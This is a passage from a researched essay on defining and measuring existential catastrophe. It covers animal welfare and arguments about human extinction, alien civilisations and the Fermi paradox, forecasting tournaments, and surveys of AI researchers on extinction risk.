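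Browning and Veit still see a reason to prevent extinctions of species whose members have good lives, because future animals can miss out on happiness just as future people can. They think the same argument gives people a reason to favour more dogs over more humans, if dogs can be as happy as humans and have needs that are easier to meet.

Ecologists and environmental philosophers often value species or ecosystems for their own sake. Sivula (2025), in *Long-term Future and Non-anthropocentric Value*, finds merit in O'Brien's core argument but wants longtermists to consider environmental values more widely. On a view like this, a mass extinction could destroy much of what humanity had the potential to protect. Ord mentions that people could one day save species from natural extinction and even carry them to other planets before Earth becomes uninhabitable. The size of the loss from a mass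 extinction depends on how much of the future's value lies in other species. If they account for 10% of it, losing them all would not be an existential catastrophe under any plausible threshold for lost value.

Greaves's formula can count an event as an existential catastrophe even when humanity's future loses no value. Suppose that humanity's future is worth 70, and that happy wild animals who would live whether or not humans survived are worth another 60. A disease then kills all the wild animals and leaves people unharmed. Humanity's future is still worth 70, so the disease doesn't meet the verbal definition, which requires the loss of a large fraction of that value. But the left-hand side of the formula includes all value in the world, so it shows a loss of 60. That is 86% of the 70 units that would be lost if humans went extinct, so the disease counts as an existential catastrophe at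 a threshold of 50%. Making the formula match the verbal definition would require leaving out animals whose lives don't depend on humanity from both sides.

### The case for human extinction

Greaves cites Todd May (2018) and David Benatar (2015) for the view that early human extinction would be a net benefit because it would stop people from harming animals, even if one simply adds up everyone's welfare. In the model of permanent farming, this is true for anyone who gives animals a weight above two thirds. At a weight of 0.8, for example, the future is worth −20, which is worse than an empty world.

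The model includes only farmed animals, but wild animals would take over the land that people left behind. O'Brien argues that if most wild animals have bad lives, human extinction could make things worse for animals overall, because there would be more wild animals and nobody left who might one day help them.

By his figures, the comparison depends heavily on whether farming lasts. If people kept farming animals at today's level for another 200 years, the animals would experience about 3.2 trillion years of suffering. On his lowest estimate, wild animals will experience nearly 20 quadrillion years of suffering over the next billion years. Even a one-in-6,000 chance that surviving humans would end wild suffering would therefore outweigh two more centuries of farming. But if farming also lasted a billion years at that level, it would cause over 800 times as much suffering as wild animals would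 experience on the same estimate.

Anyone who wants humanity to die out for animals' sake has to believe that people will probably never stop farming them, and that any good people might do for wild animals won't make up for the harm of farming. This is possible but far from obvious. It would also be much better to end animal farming than to end humanity. Browning and Veit prefer to reduce the causes of suffering, where possible, rather than the number of beings who could suffer.

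A total view could favour replacing humans with animals even if no animals were suffering. O'Brien points out in *Totalism, Animals, and the Repugnant Conclusion* that a very large population of animals with lives barely worth living can have more total welfare than a smaller population of happier humans. Many people would take this as an objection to the total view. If the aim were to fill other planets with such animals, humans or their successors would have to survive long enough to take them there.

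The definitions differ most over an extinction that would be good for animals. An extinction definition counts it as an existential catastrophe, however much the animals gain. Bostrom's 2013 definition also counts it, because it lists premature extinction separately from the destruction of potential.

Extinction can be an existential catastrophe under Ord's definition even if humanity is likely to make the future bad. Suppose the future's expected value is −20 because animal farming will probably continue, but people could still abolish it and create a future worth 100. If potential means the best that humanity could still achieve, extinction destroys all of it. Convergence Analysis accepts that an existential catastrophe could in theory be "not bad at all". Greaves's formula doesn't work when the future's expected value is negative, as it is here.

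### Measuring catastrophes in human lives

Some people doubt that human extinction would be bad, because of what humans do to animals. Greaves suggests that they could set the benchmark as the intrinsic value of the human lives that premature extinction would prevent. To qualify, an event would have to destroy more value than a large fraction of that amount. The loss from the event could still include effects on animals.

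Suppose again that *w* is 0.8, so human lives are worth 100 and farmed animals' lives are worth −120. If the threshold is 50%, an event must cause a loss of more than 50 units to qualify. The last column below shows the result of ignoring animals in both the benchmark and the loss.

| Event | Effect on humans | Effect on animals | Total cost | Catastrophe with a human-lives benchmark? | Catastrophe if animals don't count at all? |
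|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| Permanent dictatorship, farming continues | −98 | 0 | 98 | Yes | Yes |
| Permanent dictatorship, farming falls by half | −98 | +60 | 38 | No | Yes |
| Animal suffering doubles | 0 | −120 | 120 | Yes | No |
| Painless human extinction | −100 | +120 | −20 | No | Yes |

The benchmark fixes the main problem, because an event that changes nothing no longer counts as an existential catastrophe and a dictatorship does, even for someone who thinks extinction would be a gain. But a dictatorship stops counting if it makes people too poor to buy much meat, even though they are just as badly off. Ignoring animals would avoid this result, but then no amount of animal suffering could be an existential catastrophe, and human extinction would count as one even for people who think it would be good.

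The benchmark also becomes very easy to reach if animals matter much more in total than people do. The lower estimate for an exponent of 0.188 puts the total welfare of animals, good or bad, at 330 times that of humans. On that estimate, half the value of all human lives equals only about 0.15% of the total for animals. A permanent change in fishing or land use that made animals worse off by slightly more than that would count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody noticed it.

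## Risks from aliens and the existence of other civilisations

Nobody has found any sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. If it exists, it could destroy humanity, and it could also contain a great deal of value independent of humans. Existing definitions of existential risk easily cover an alien attack. It is harder to say whether human extinction would matter less if other civilisations exist.

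### Killed by aliens

The definitions describe what humanity loses and don't mention the cause, so hostile aliens count just as asteroids do. If aliens killed everyone next year, that would normally be an existential catastrophe under every definition. If they enslaved everyone forever, that would not count under the extinction definition, which also excludes permanent dictatorships run by humans.

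In 2002 Bostrom included "Killed by an extraterrestrial civilization" in his list of existential disasters. He classed it as a "whimper" because he expected it to happen late and slowly. He thought humans were very unlikely to meet aliens soon. By the time they did, humans might have spread across many galaxies, and even enemies with far better technology would need a long time to conquer them. Aliens could also destroy such a civilisation by accident, if one of their physics experiments triggered a change in the vacuum of space that spread outwards. Bostrom was happy to leave these risks to future generations, since people today can do nothing about them.

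A successful alien invasion this century would be a "bang", because it would end humanity suddenly. In Bostrom's 2013 classification, such an invasion would count as human extinction if it came before technological maturity and as subsequent ruination if it came afterwards.

### What contact might do

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, sorted possible encounters into beneficial, neutral and harmful ones. They counted any effect of aliens on humanity as contact, including the discovery that aliens exist. They gave no probabilities, and warned that a long list of harmful scenarios doesn't mean harm is likely.

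Baum and colleagues worry mainly about the likely gap in technology. Humans have had radio for only about a century, so a civilisation that can cross interstellar space is almost certainly more advanced and would almost certainly win a fight with humans. But they doubt that aliens would come for food or slaves. Earth's organic molecules may be useless to aliens as food, and a society capable of such a journey has probably found easier ways to feed itself and get work done.

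Aliens could also do harm without meaning to. They might bring a disease, although a germ that evolved on another planet may be unable to infect anything here. They might lose control of an artificial intelligence or of probes that copy themselves. Even a radio message could be dangerous if it led people to build a harmful device. Many of these accidents would not be existential catastrophes. An alien crop disease, for example, could cause a terrible famine, but humanity might recover.

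Contact could also reduce existential risk. Carl Sagan suggested that benevolent aliens might use their first message to explain how to avoid technological catastrophes.

Baum and colleagues think that aliens are less likely to destroy humanity for its resources. Their view relies on earlier work by two of them. Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009), in *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, pointed out that a civilisation could spread across the galaxy in 1 to 100 million years, while the galaxy's main disk is about 10 billion years old. If exponential expansion were sustainable, another civilisation should have reached us already. They suggested that civilisations that expand exponentially collapse, so any that survive probably use resources sustainably.

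This is only mildly reassuring because, as Baum and colleagues admit, a civilisation could expand as fast as is sustainable and still consume everything in its path. Ecological limits may also slow machines less than living things. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, distinguishes a species that gradually settles inviting worlds from the "indifferent, machine-like expansion" of self-copying probes.

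### Sending messages

Some astronomers have deliberately sent radio messages into space, hoping for an answer. The geographer Jared Diamond called astronomers preparing to do so "naïve, even dangerous", because humans have so often killed or enslaved the people and apes they discovered. Martin Ryle, a Nobel Prize-winning astronomer, also opposed such messages because he feared an attack.

The argument that it's too late to hide doesn't show that sending messages to aliens adds no danger, because deliberate messages can carry much further than the signals we already leak. Baum and colleagues note that radio and television signals have been leaking into space for decades, so aliens within 100 light years could already have picked up the earliest ones. But *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) cites estimates that aliens could detect humanity's ordinary radiation from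 about 60 light years away, and special transmissions from between 100 and 4,800 light years. At the upper figure, a message would reach a volume of space about half a million times larger than ordinary radiation does.

In 2011, Baum and colleagues recommended caution in messages to aliens. They suggested starting with simple mathematics and leaving out human biology, since hostile aliens could use a description of DNA to design a weapon. Earlier messages had already described DNA. They also suggested cutting greenhouse gas emissions, because aliens might see the change in Earth's atmosphere and take humanity for a rapidly expanding threat. Baum and colleagues accept that there may be much stronger reasons to cut emissions.

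Sending aliens a message with a one-in-a-million chance of provoking a fatal attack would create an existential risk. It wouldn't be an existential catastrophe under an expected-value definition, because it would reduce the expected value of humanity's future by only about a millionth. It might be worthwhile if there were a larger chance of getting life-saving advice. Baum and colleagues call for a formal risk analysis, but nobody has observed aliens, so there is no data on them from which to estimate either probability.

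### Losing distant space

Aliens could keep humanity out of distant galaxies without any fighting. People who set out to settle space might find half the galaxies they had hoped to reach already occupied by aliens. If potential is the best future that was ever open to humanity, people would have lost none of it, because those galaxies were never available, and would only have learned that their potential was smaller than they thought.

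It's different if people could have got there first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimate that humanity could meet expanding aliens in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Suppose that humanity and its neighbours expand at the same speed, and that they would meet after a billion years if humanity set out now. If humanity waits 10 million years first, its borders end up 0.5% closer to home and it gets about 1.5% less space. If they would meet after only 200 million years, the same delay costs about 7%. (This ignores the expansion of the universe, which by Ord's figure would cost another 0.2%.)

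Humanity therefore loses more by waiting if it has neighbours. But if humanity would meet them after a billion years, it would have to wait about 400 million years to lose half of its space, so a few centuries of caution would not come close to an existential catastrophe.

Humanity's potential shrinks however the aliens use the space they take. Whether the universe is any worse off depends on what they do there.

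### Humanity's potential or the universe's

Convergence Analysis rejects defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of "the long-term potential for value in the universe". This definition might seem natural because it doesn't mention humanity, and Ord doesn't mean to exclude creatures elsewhere in the cosmos.

Suppose there are a thousand civilisations, including humanity, and each has a future worth 100 units. Human extinction would destroy 100 of the universe's 100,000 units of potential, or 0.1%, which is too small a share to count as an existential catastrophe under any plausible threshold. Yet it would destroy all of humanity's potential. It would also be no less bad than if humanity were alone, since 100 units would be lost either way.

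The cosmic wording can also count events that don't affect humans. If a chain of exploding stars wiped out 900 of the thousand civilisations, the universe would lose 90% of its potential, while people on Earth might never notice. That would be terrible, but people working on existential risk couldn't do anything about it.

Greaves therefore looks at the absolute loss, and not at the share of all the value in the cosmos. This is why her measure of humanity's future leaves out happiness that aliens would have anyway. (Her formula, taken literally, would still count the exploding stars, for the same reason that it counts a disease that kills only wild animals.)

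This separation is harder to maintain if there is a limit to how much value the universe can contain. Suppose the limit is 100 and each flourishing civilisation closes half of the remaining gap. Humanity would add 50 if it were alone, but only about 0.05 if ten other civilisations already existed. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi find it absurd that alien civilisations should affect what people ought to do today. They add that someone who believes in such a limit might still behave much like someone who simply adds up value, because humans can change a vast total only slightly, and within that small range each addition counts for nearly the same amount.

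### If somebody else would fill the gap

Greaves can ignore aliens who would exist whatever happens on Earth, but not aliens whose behaviour depends on whether humans survive. If humanity died out, the second group might settle the part of space that humans would have used.

If humanity's future is worth 100, and there is a 50% chance that aliens would create equal value in the same region of space after human extinction, then the expected loss to the universe from extinction is 50 instead of 100. Under a lost-potential definition, extinction is still just as clearly an existential catastrophe, because humanity loses all of its potential.

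It is also an existential catastrophe under Greaves's definition, because she measures every event against painless extinction. But extinction now destroys less value, so a smaller loss is enough for another event to count as an existential catastrophe. The table shows this for a setback that permanently lowers the value of humanity's future by 30 units while humans continue to occupy their region.

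| Chance that equally good aliens would replace humanity | Expected loss from extinction | The 30-unit setback as a share of that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 30% |
| 50% | 50 | 60% |
| 90% | 10 | 300% |
| 100% | 0 | Undefined |

With a threshold of 50%, the setback isn't an existential catastrophe if humanity is alone, but it is one if there is an even chance of replacement, although it affects people in the same way in both cases. In the second row, a permanent dictatorship worth 20 would be worse than extinction, because it loses 80 units and keeps the aliens out. These results make sense for someone who cares only about the total, but it seems wrong for the label to depend so heavily on who lives a billion light years away. Measuring losses against the value of human lives alone would avoid this dependence.

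The loss from human extinction also depends on what any aliens who replaced humans would do. Suppose humans would create 100 units of value, and there is an even chance that aliens would come if humans died out. If the aliens would create half as much value as humans, the expected loss from extinction is 75 units. If they would fill the region with misery worth −50, the expected loss is 125. People have some idea of what humans value and none of what aliens value, which is a reason to expect that most aliens would do less of what humans would approve of on reflection. But aliens could also be kinder than humans.

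Convergence Analysis doubts that the chance of unrelated moral agents replacing humans should much affect how much people value reducing existential risk, and refers readers to *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* for related arguments. This doubt seems right unless replacement is nearly certain and the replacements would be nearly as good as humans. On the total view, extinction would still be vastly worse than any disaster so far, even if it is only half as bad as it first seemed.

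The replacement could also come from Earth, where another intelligent species might evolve after humans die out. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that the fate of such a species "would not strictly be part of the future of humanity". A new species could also evolve if humans moved to other planets and left a habitable Earth behind, but it would then add to humanity's future instead of replacing it.

If a new species took 132 million years to appear, as Grilo supposed, only about 2.6% of the galaxies now within reach would become unreachable in that time, at Ord's rate. That loss matters much less than whether the species would evolve at all and whether it would do anything good with the remaining galaxies.

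### Humans as the danger

Humans might invade alien civilisations, although in most stories about contact the aliens attack. Baum and colleagues left effects on aliens out of their paper to keep it short, but stressed that somebody should study those effects.

Suppose humanity's own future is worth 100, but its settlers will wipe out three alien civilisations worth 100 each. Humanity's survival then has a total value of 100 − 300 = −200. This outcome isn't an existential catastrophe under an extinction definition, because humanity is thriving. It can be one under Ord's definition, because humanity's potential includes what people could do for creatures elsewhere. The catastrophe would occur when people could no longer prevent the destruction, for example when somebody launched self-copying probes that nobody could recall.

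Under an expected-value definition, the launch would be a loss of 300 units if nobody had expected it, three times the loss from painless extinction. Anyone who leaves aliens out of humanity's potential would have to call this future a complete success.

Baum and colleagues also imagine aliens who care equally about every civilisation and destroy humanity to stop it from harming the others. If humans really were about to kill three civilisations and nothing else could prevent it, the attack would improve the outcome from −200 to 0. It would still be an existential catastrophe under an extinction definition, and also under a lost-potential definition if people could still have changed their minds.

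### How common civilisations are

The chance of replacement depends on how many civilisations exist. The Drake equation, a standard way to estimate this number, multiplies seven factors, including how often stars form, what fraction of suitable planets develop life and how long a civilisation remains detectable. People usually enter a single best guess for each factor and often get a large number. They then ask why no other civilisation has contacted us, a puzzle known as the Fermi paradox.

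Sandberg and colleagues argue that the puzzle comes from using a single guess for each factor. In a simple example, they multiply nine factors to get the chance that a civilisation arises around a given star. Each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then contain about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it contains none is practically zero. But drawing each factor at random from its range leaves the galaxy empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors are enough to make civilisations extremely rare.

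They then used ranges they thought reflected current science. The origin of life is by far the greatest uncertainty. They gave its rate a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, because nobody knows how unlikely the necessary chemistry is.

| | Chance of being alone in the galaxy | Chance of being alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Before considering that nobody has seen aliens | 52% | 38% |
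| Afterwards | 53–99.6% | 39–85% |

The ranges in the bottom row depend on which evidence one uses. Astronomers have detected no alien radio signals from nearby stars, but they have searched so few that this changes the ranges little. The absence of any alien settlement matters much more, because expanding aliens would have had plenty of time to get here.

The paper's result depends heavily on its range for the origin of life, which is a matter of judgement. But even with the most optimistic published guesses for every other factor, it still found a 32% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe. Its conclusion that seeing no sign of aliens shouldn't surprise anyone therefore looks fairly secure, even if the exact percentages don't.

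In *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation*, Baak and Snoek (2026) object that Sandberg and colleagues ignore the evidence of humanity's own existence. They argue that this is strong evidence against any theory that predicts only a millionth of a civilisation in the observable universe. They therefore reject predictions below 0.051 civilisations, which would give less than a 5% chance of even one. This reduces the share of possibilities in which humanity should expect to be alone in the observable universe from 26%, in their reconstruction of the 2018 model, to 2.4%. The share for the galaxy falls only from 48% to 32%.

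Their argument contradicts a well-known one by the physicist Brandon Carter, who reasoned that people can only find themselves on a planet where life arose, so finding life on Earth shows nothing about how rare life is. Baak and Snoek follow Daniel Whitmire, who replies that people should ask how likely the evidence was beforehand. Many heads in a row are evidence that a coin has two heads, even though the tosses are already over.

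The coin comparison isn't convincing, because people can watch a coin land tails, but nobody can observe a universe without observers. The universe also seems to be far larger than the part people can see. If it is large enough, civilisations would arise somewhere even if they averaged only one per million regions the size of the observable universe, and each would find at least one civilisation, itself, in its own region. Baak and Snoek's 2.4% covers only cases where the expected number of civilisations is below 1, so it isn't the chance that humanity is alone. If the expected number is exactly 1, they calculate a 42% chance that others exist, and so a 58% chance that humanity is alone.

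### Civilisations that expand

Hanson and colleagues instead start by asking why humans appeared so early. They assume that advanced life requires several "hard steps", each so unlikely that it would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing all of them is then proportional to the time available raised to the power of the number of steps. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance.

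Many small stars will far outlast the Sun. Hanson and colleagues calculate that over 99% of advanced life should therefore appear after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no suitable planet lasts more than 50 billion years. They explain humanity's early arrival by proposing that expanding aliens will soon fill the universe, after which no new civilisation can arise in empty space as humanity did.

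Their model has three parameters:

- how often expanding civilisations appear, which they estimate by assuming that today is a typical date for one to start;
- how fast these civilisations expand, which must be close to the speed of light, or people would probably see some of them in the sky;
- how steeply the chance of advanced life rises with time, which they estimate from the timing of events in Earth's history.

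On these assumptions, expanding aliens already control 40–50% of the universe, and each civilisation will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If humans died out, neighbouring civilisations would almost certainly fill their region in the end. But the most pessimistic estimate from Sandberg and colleagues gives only a 15% chance that any neighbours exist. Someone undecided between the two models might reasonably put the chance that aliens would replace humanity near one half.

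Nobody has observed an expanding civilisation, and most of the assumptions behind the 40–50% figure are open to doubt. Kipping notes that other researchers have "forcefully challenged" the hard-steps idea. The model also assumes that humanity's place in time is typical, and *SETI in 2020* (2021), a review of the search for alien intelligence, reports a warning against that assumption. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expansion would be easy to see, since machines could spread quietly. *Do SETI Optimists Have a Fine-Tuning Problem?* (2024) finds the picture in tension with the principle that the universe looks much the same everywhere, but adds that astronomers could test it by searching other galaxies.

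Kipping's own model doesn't use hard steps. It describes waves of expansion, such as self-copying probes, that start at random and prevent new observers from arising in each galaxy they reach. If the waves travel at a tenth of the speed of light and could begin 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, they would have reached half the universe by now if more than about one had started per million galaxies. This supports Hanson and colleagues' basic point that a few aggressive civilisations could fill a lot of space, but it doesn't show that any exist.

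Spahn and Teufl (2026), in *Revisiting the Fermi Paradox*, model the stages by which a planet's life gains the ability to communicate between stars. They conclude that if Earth's timeline is typical, the lack of contact with other civilisations is probably to be expected.

### Why finding life would be bad news

Bostrom argued in 2002 that, since nobody has seen a civilisation spreading through space, at least one step between an Earth-like planet and such a civilisation must be extremely improbable. This step is called the Great Filter. Humanity may have been extraordinarily lucky and already passed it, but if it is still ahead, something stops almost every civilisation that gets this far and will probably stop humanity too.

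The step could well be in the past. Bostrom's candidates include the first molecules that copied themselves, the first complex cells and the beginning of sexual reproduction. But he wrote that finding independently evolved life on another planet "would be bad news", because some of those steps would then look easy.

If the filter is equally likely to be at the origin of life, the rise of complex organisms, the rise of technology, or some point after that, there is a 25% chance that it is still ahead. Finding independently evolved microbes on Mars would practically rule out the origin of life and raise the chance to 33%. Finding fossils of complex animals there would also rule out the rise of complex organisms and raise it to 50%. This is why Bostrom said that finding a relatively advanced life-form would be "especially depressing".

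A future filter need not be a disaster, because it only has to stop civilisations from spreading visibly, and they might prefer to stay at home. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if even one other quiet civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy, fewer than about one in 10,000 such civilisations probably go on to expand. They consider these odds a bad sign for humanity's future, although they allow that it might be better if our descendants didn't expand. If the rest lived happily on their own planets, they avoided extinction, but on the total view they may have wasted nearly all of their potential.

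Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that humanity will soon die out. A future filter would have to be extremely reliable to explain it, since even if 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves, the rest could still fill the galaxy. The silence also mainly affects estimates of how often life begins, the factor people know least about. In their model, it lowers the median estimate of that rate by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but the median lifetime of a civilisation by a factor of about 2 at most.

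Bostrom could accept all of this. He also thought that little could be inferred about humanity's prospects from the filter argument on the evidence available in 2002, and his warning was about what people might find later. Sandberg and colleagues say that their conclusion could change if scientists became much less uncertain about the steps in humanity's past. Finding life nearby that arose independently would greatly reduce the uncertainty about the origin of life, but the later steps might still be very unlikely.

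The microbes wouldn't harm people. Like the news that a regime is permanent, they would be evidence of a danger that already existed, so finding them wouldn't be an existential catastrophe on Greaves's preferred approach. Destroying the samples wouldn't make humanity safer, and people who knew about the danger might have a better chance of avoiding it.

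## Measuring existential risk under competing definitions

Nearly all evidence about existential risk is indirect, because nobody can count existential catastrophes the way insurers count house fires. Forecasters therefore ask about outcomes that are easier to define, and other people often quote the answers as if they measured existential risk itself.

### Nothing to count

Humans have never gone extinct, so there are no past cases of existential catastrophe under an extinction definition. There are none under the other definitions either, as far as anyone can tell, because every empire so far has fallen and humanity has recovered from every collapse. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the subject as one with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". For example, someone who forecasts extinction by 2100 can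 only learn each year that it hasn't happened yet.

Humanity's long survival seems to put an upper limit on the risk of extinction from natural disasters. *Homo sapiens* has lasted at least 200,000 years. If the natural risk had been 1% per century, the chance of lasting that long would have been about two in a billion, so the real risk was probably much lower. The record for new technologies is too short to set a similarly tight limit. Even if nuclear weapons had carried a 1% risk of extinction every year, humanity would still have had about a 45% chance of surviving the past 80 years.

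The record of survival may also mislead, because only survivors can look at it. If the inhabitants of a thousand planets each had a 90% chance of dying out, they would survive on about a hundred. Historians there would find no extinctions in their past, just as they would if there had never been any danger. Survival could still be some evidence of safety. If there were also a thousand safe planets, about ten in every eleven surviving civilisations would live on one of those. Carter and Whitmire disagreed over the same issue in the case of the origin of life.

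This problem mainly affects estimates of extinction risk. People would still be alive to observe a permanent dictatorship, so the absence of one so far is more straightforward evidence about how likely one is.

### Losses that nobody can observe

A dictatorship that will last forever may look the same in its first year as one that will fall in its fiftieth. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add that failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that recovery is impossible. One also needs evidence about why it would stay impossible. After imperial Rome declined, western Europe had no city as big until about 1800, when London reached a million people. An observer in the year 700 might have concluded that it would never have one again.

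This problem affects any definition that requires a permanent loss, including Bostrom's, Ord's and any version of Greaves's that adds a condition of permanence. It hardly affects an extinction definition, since extinction is about as permanent as any outcome can be. A definition based on expected value needs only a probability that the loss is permanent, but there are no past cases from which to estimate it.

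Both broader definitions also require comparing the actual future with one that never happens. Two historians might agree on every detail of life under a dictatorship and both value its whole future at 10 units. If one thinks a free humanity could have expected a future worth 12 units and the other thinks 100, the first will conclude that the takeover destroyed 17% of the value and the second that it destroyed 90%. No later discovery about the dictatorship could show which of them is right. Forecasting extinction requires very little of this comparison, because extinction by 2100 would be premature on anyone's account.

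### Values and thresholds

People with a complete record of the future could still disagree about how much value or potential had been lost. For example, whether a world with permanent animal farming counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how much animals matter, and forecasters disagree about that. If a survey asked only for the chance of an existential catastrophe, each respondent would apply their own values, and the median answer wouldn't be the probability of any single event. Defining existential catastrophe as extinction mostly avoids this problem, but if machines replaced humans, someone would still have to decide whether the machines could feel.

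The threshold is also a problem for both broader definitions. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 3% chance to losing between 50% and 90% of the future's expected value, and a 2% chance to losing more. Existential risk is then 5% with a 50% threshold and 2% with a 90% threshold. Greaves is content to leave the threshold, α, vague, which is fine in a philosophical definition, but forecasters answering the same question need to use the same number.

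### A tournament with numerical definitions

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, avoided most of these problems by counting people. *The Extinction Tournament* defines a "catastrophe" as an event that killed more than 10% of the population within five years, and "extinction" as fewer than 5,000 people being left.

The first standard is so strict that it's unclear whether any event in recorded history would meet it. Genghis Khan's armies and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's people, but over decades.

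According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 forecasters took part. Some were experts on particular dangers, and the others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. They held discussions in four stages over four months. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the overall medians, and the institute published separate figures for AI.

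| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's views during the discussion. Individual forecasts also varied widely around the medians. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* found that 5 of 157 forecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at exactly zero, and 10 of 161 did so for extinction by nuclear war.

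Checking the forecasts against events hasn't shown which group to trust. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* discusses questions that resolve by 2030, such as how many international health emergencies will kill at least 10,000 people. The answers may show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different views about the long run.

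They won't test the extinction forecasts directly. If the risk were spread evenly over the years to 2100, humanity's chance of surviving from 2023 to 2030 would be 99.4% by the experts' figure and 99.9% by the superforecasters'. Surviving until then would therefore be almost no evidence about which group was right.

The experts' estimates of 6% for extinction and 20% for a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people also don't give a range for existential risk in the broader senses. Their estimate of that risk could be above 20%, because a world government could take permanent control without killing many people, and neither question covers that. It could also be below 6%, because the tournament would count a catastrophe with 4,000 survivors as extinction, even though they might rebuild civilisation within a few thousand years and humanity might lose only a small part of its potential.

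The forecasters stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before the release of ChatGPT, so their figures for AI are now mostly of historical interest.

### "Similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed machine-learning researchers since 2016 and uses a wider wording. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports its 2023 survey, in which respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some respondents saw a version limited to the next 100 years, and others saw one about humans being unable to control AI systems. Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave more than a 10% chance, depending on the version.

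The wording sensibly covers a future where humans survive but have lost all control, which a question about extinction alone leaves out. But respondents give a single probability, so a researcher who assigns 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment gives the same answer as one who assigns the reverse. Each respondent must also decide what counts as "similarly" severe.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the version without a time limit got a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% in 2023. The newest comparable results come from a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on that survey, gives a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3%. The median doubled, while the mean rose by 2.1 percentage points. Some of the apparent jump in the median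 may come from people choosing round numbers such as 5 and 10.

About 10% of the people AI Impacts invited replied, and 1,580 remained in the analysis. Researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less than they used to at the conferences AI Impacts drew on. Across all three versions, 51% of respondents gave *at least* a 10% chance. The 2023 paper reported the share who gave *more than* 10%, so the two shares aren't directly comparable, especially when the median answer is exactly 10%.

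*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that different wordings can change experts' answers substantially. In the latest survey, this effect is more striking in the questions about automation than in those about extinction. Respondents gave machines an even chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When asked about automating every *occupation*, they gave 2098.

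The organisers of a public event at Harvard reused the extinction question but added the condition that AI development was "unimpeded". Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5%. The figure probably reflects who chose to attend more than the extra word, but the organisers also offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank to fill in, so nobody can separate the causes. The 2026 paper *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 AI models the original question. It cautions that their answers aren't independent judgements and probably echo the published polls. Their agreement with the researchers therefore adds little evidence.

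Some studies use much lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several anonymous rounds, letting them revise their answers after seeing other people's reasons. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophe" here meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. COVID-19 easily exceeded the first two thresholds. The tournament's definition of "catastrophe" requires about 800 times as many deaths as the survey's million-death threshold, so the two sets of figures don't conflict.

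### Ord's one in six

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six, and asked readers to treat his estimates as rough orders of magnitude. The tournament's figures of 6% and 1% are much lower, but they are answers to a different question, so they are not necessarily more optimistic.

Ord's figure includes unrecoverable collapses and dystopias, and it counts a catastrophe once it becomes unavoidable. If something this century made extinction in 2300 certain, it would count towards his one in six but not towards the tournament's figure for extinction by 2100. His estimate also covers 100 years, while the tournament's covers 78. Only this last difference can be corrected with arithmetic. At a constant yearly risk, one in six over a century is about 13% over 78 years.

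An expert could accept both the 13% and the tournament experts' 6% if they expected the other 7 points to come from collapse, dystopia, and extinctions that become unavoidable before 2100 but happen later. Ord may really be more pessimistic than the median expert, and is very probably more pessimistic than the median superforecaster, but subtracting these figures doesn't show by how much.

Published work sometimes confuses existential risk with extinction risk. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) includes a table of what appear to be Ord's estimates of existential risk, including 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for climate change, but describes them as the chances of these threats "actually causing human extinction". The error could be large for climate change, because a collapse without recovery seems easier to imagine than everyone dying.

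### The definition in American law

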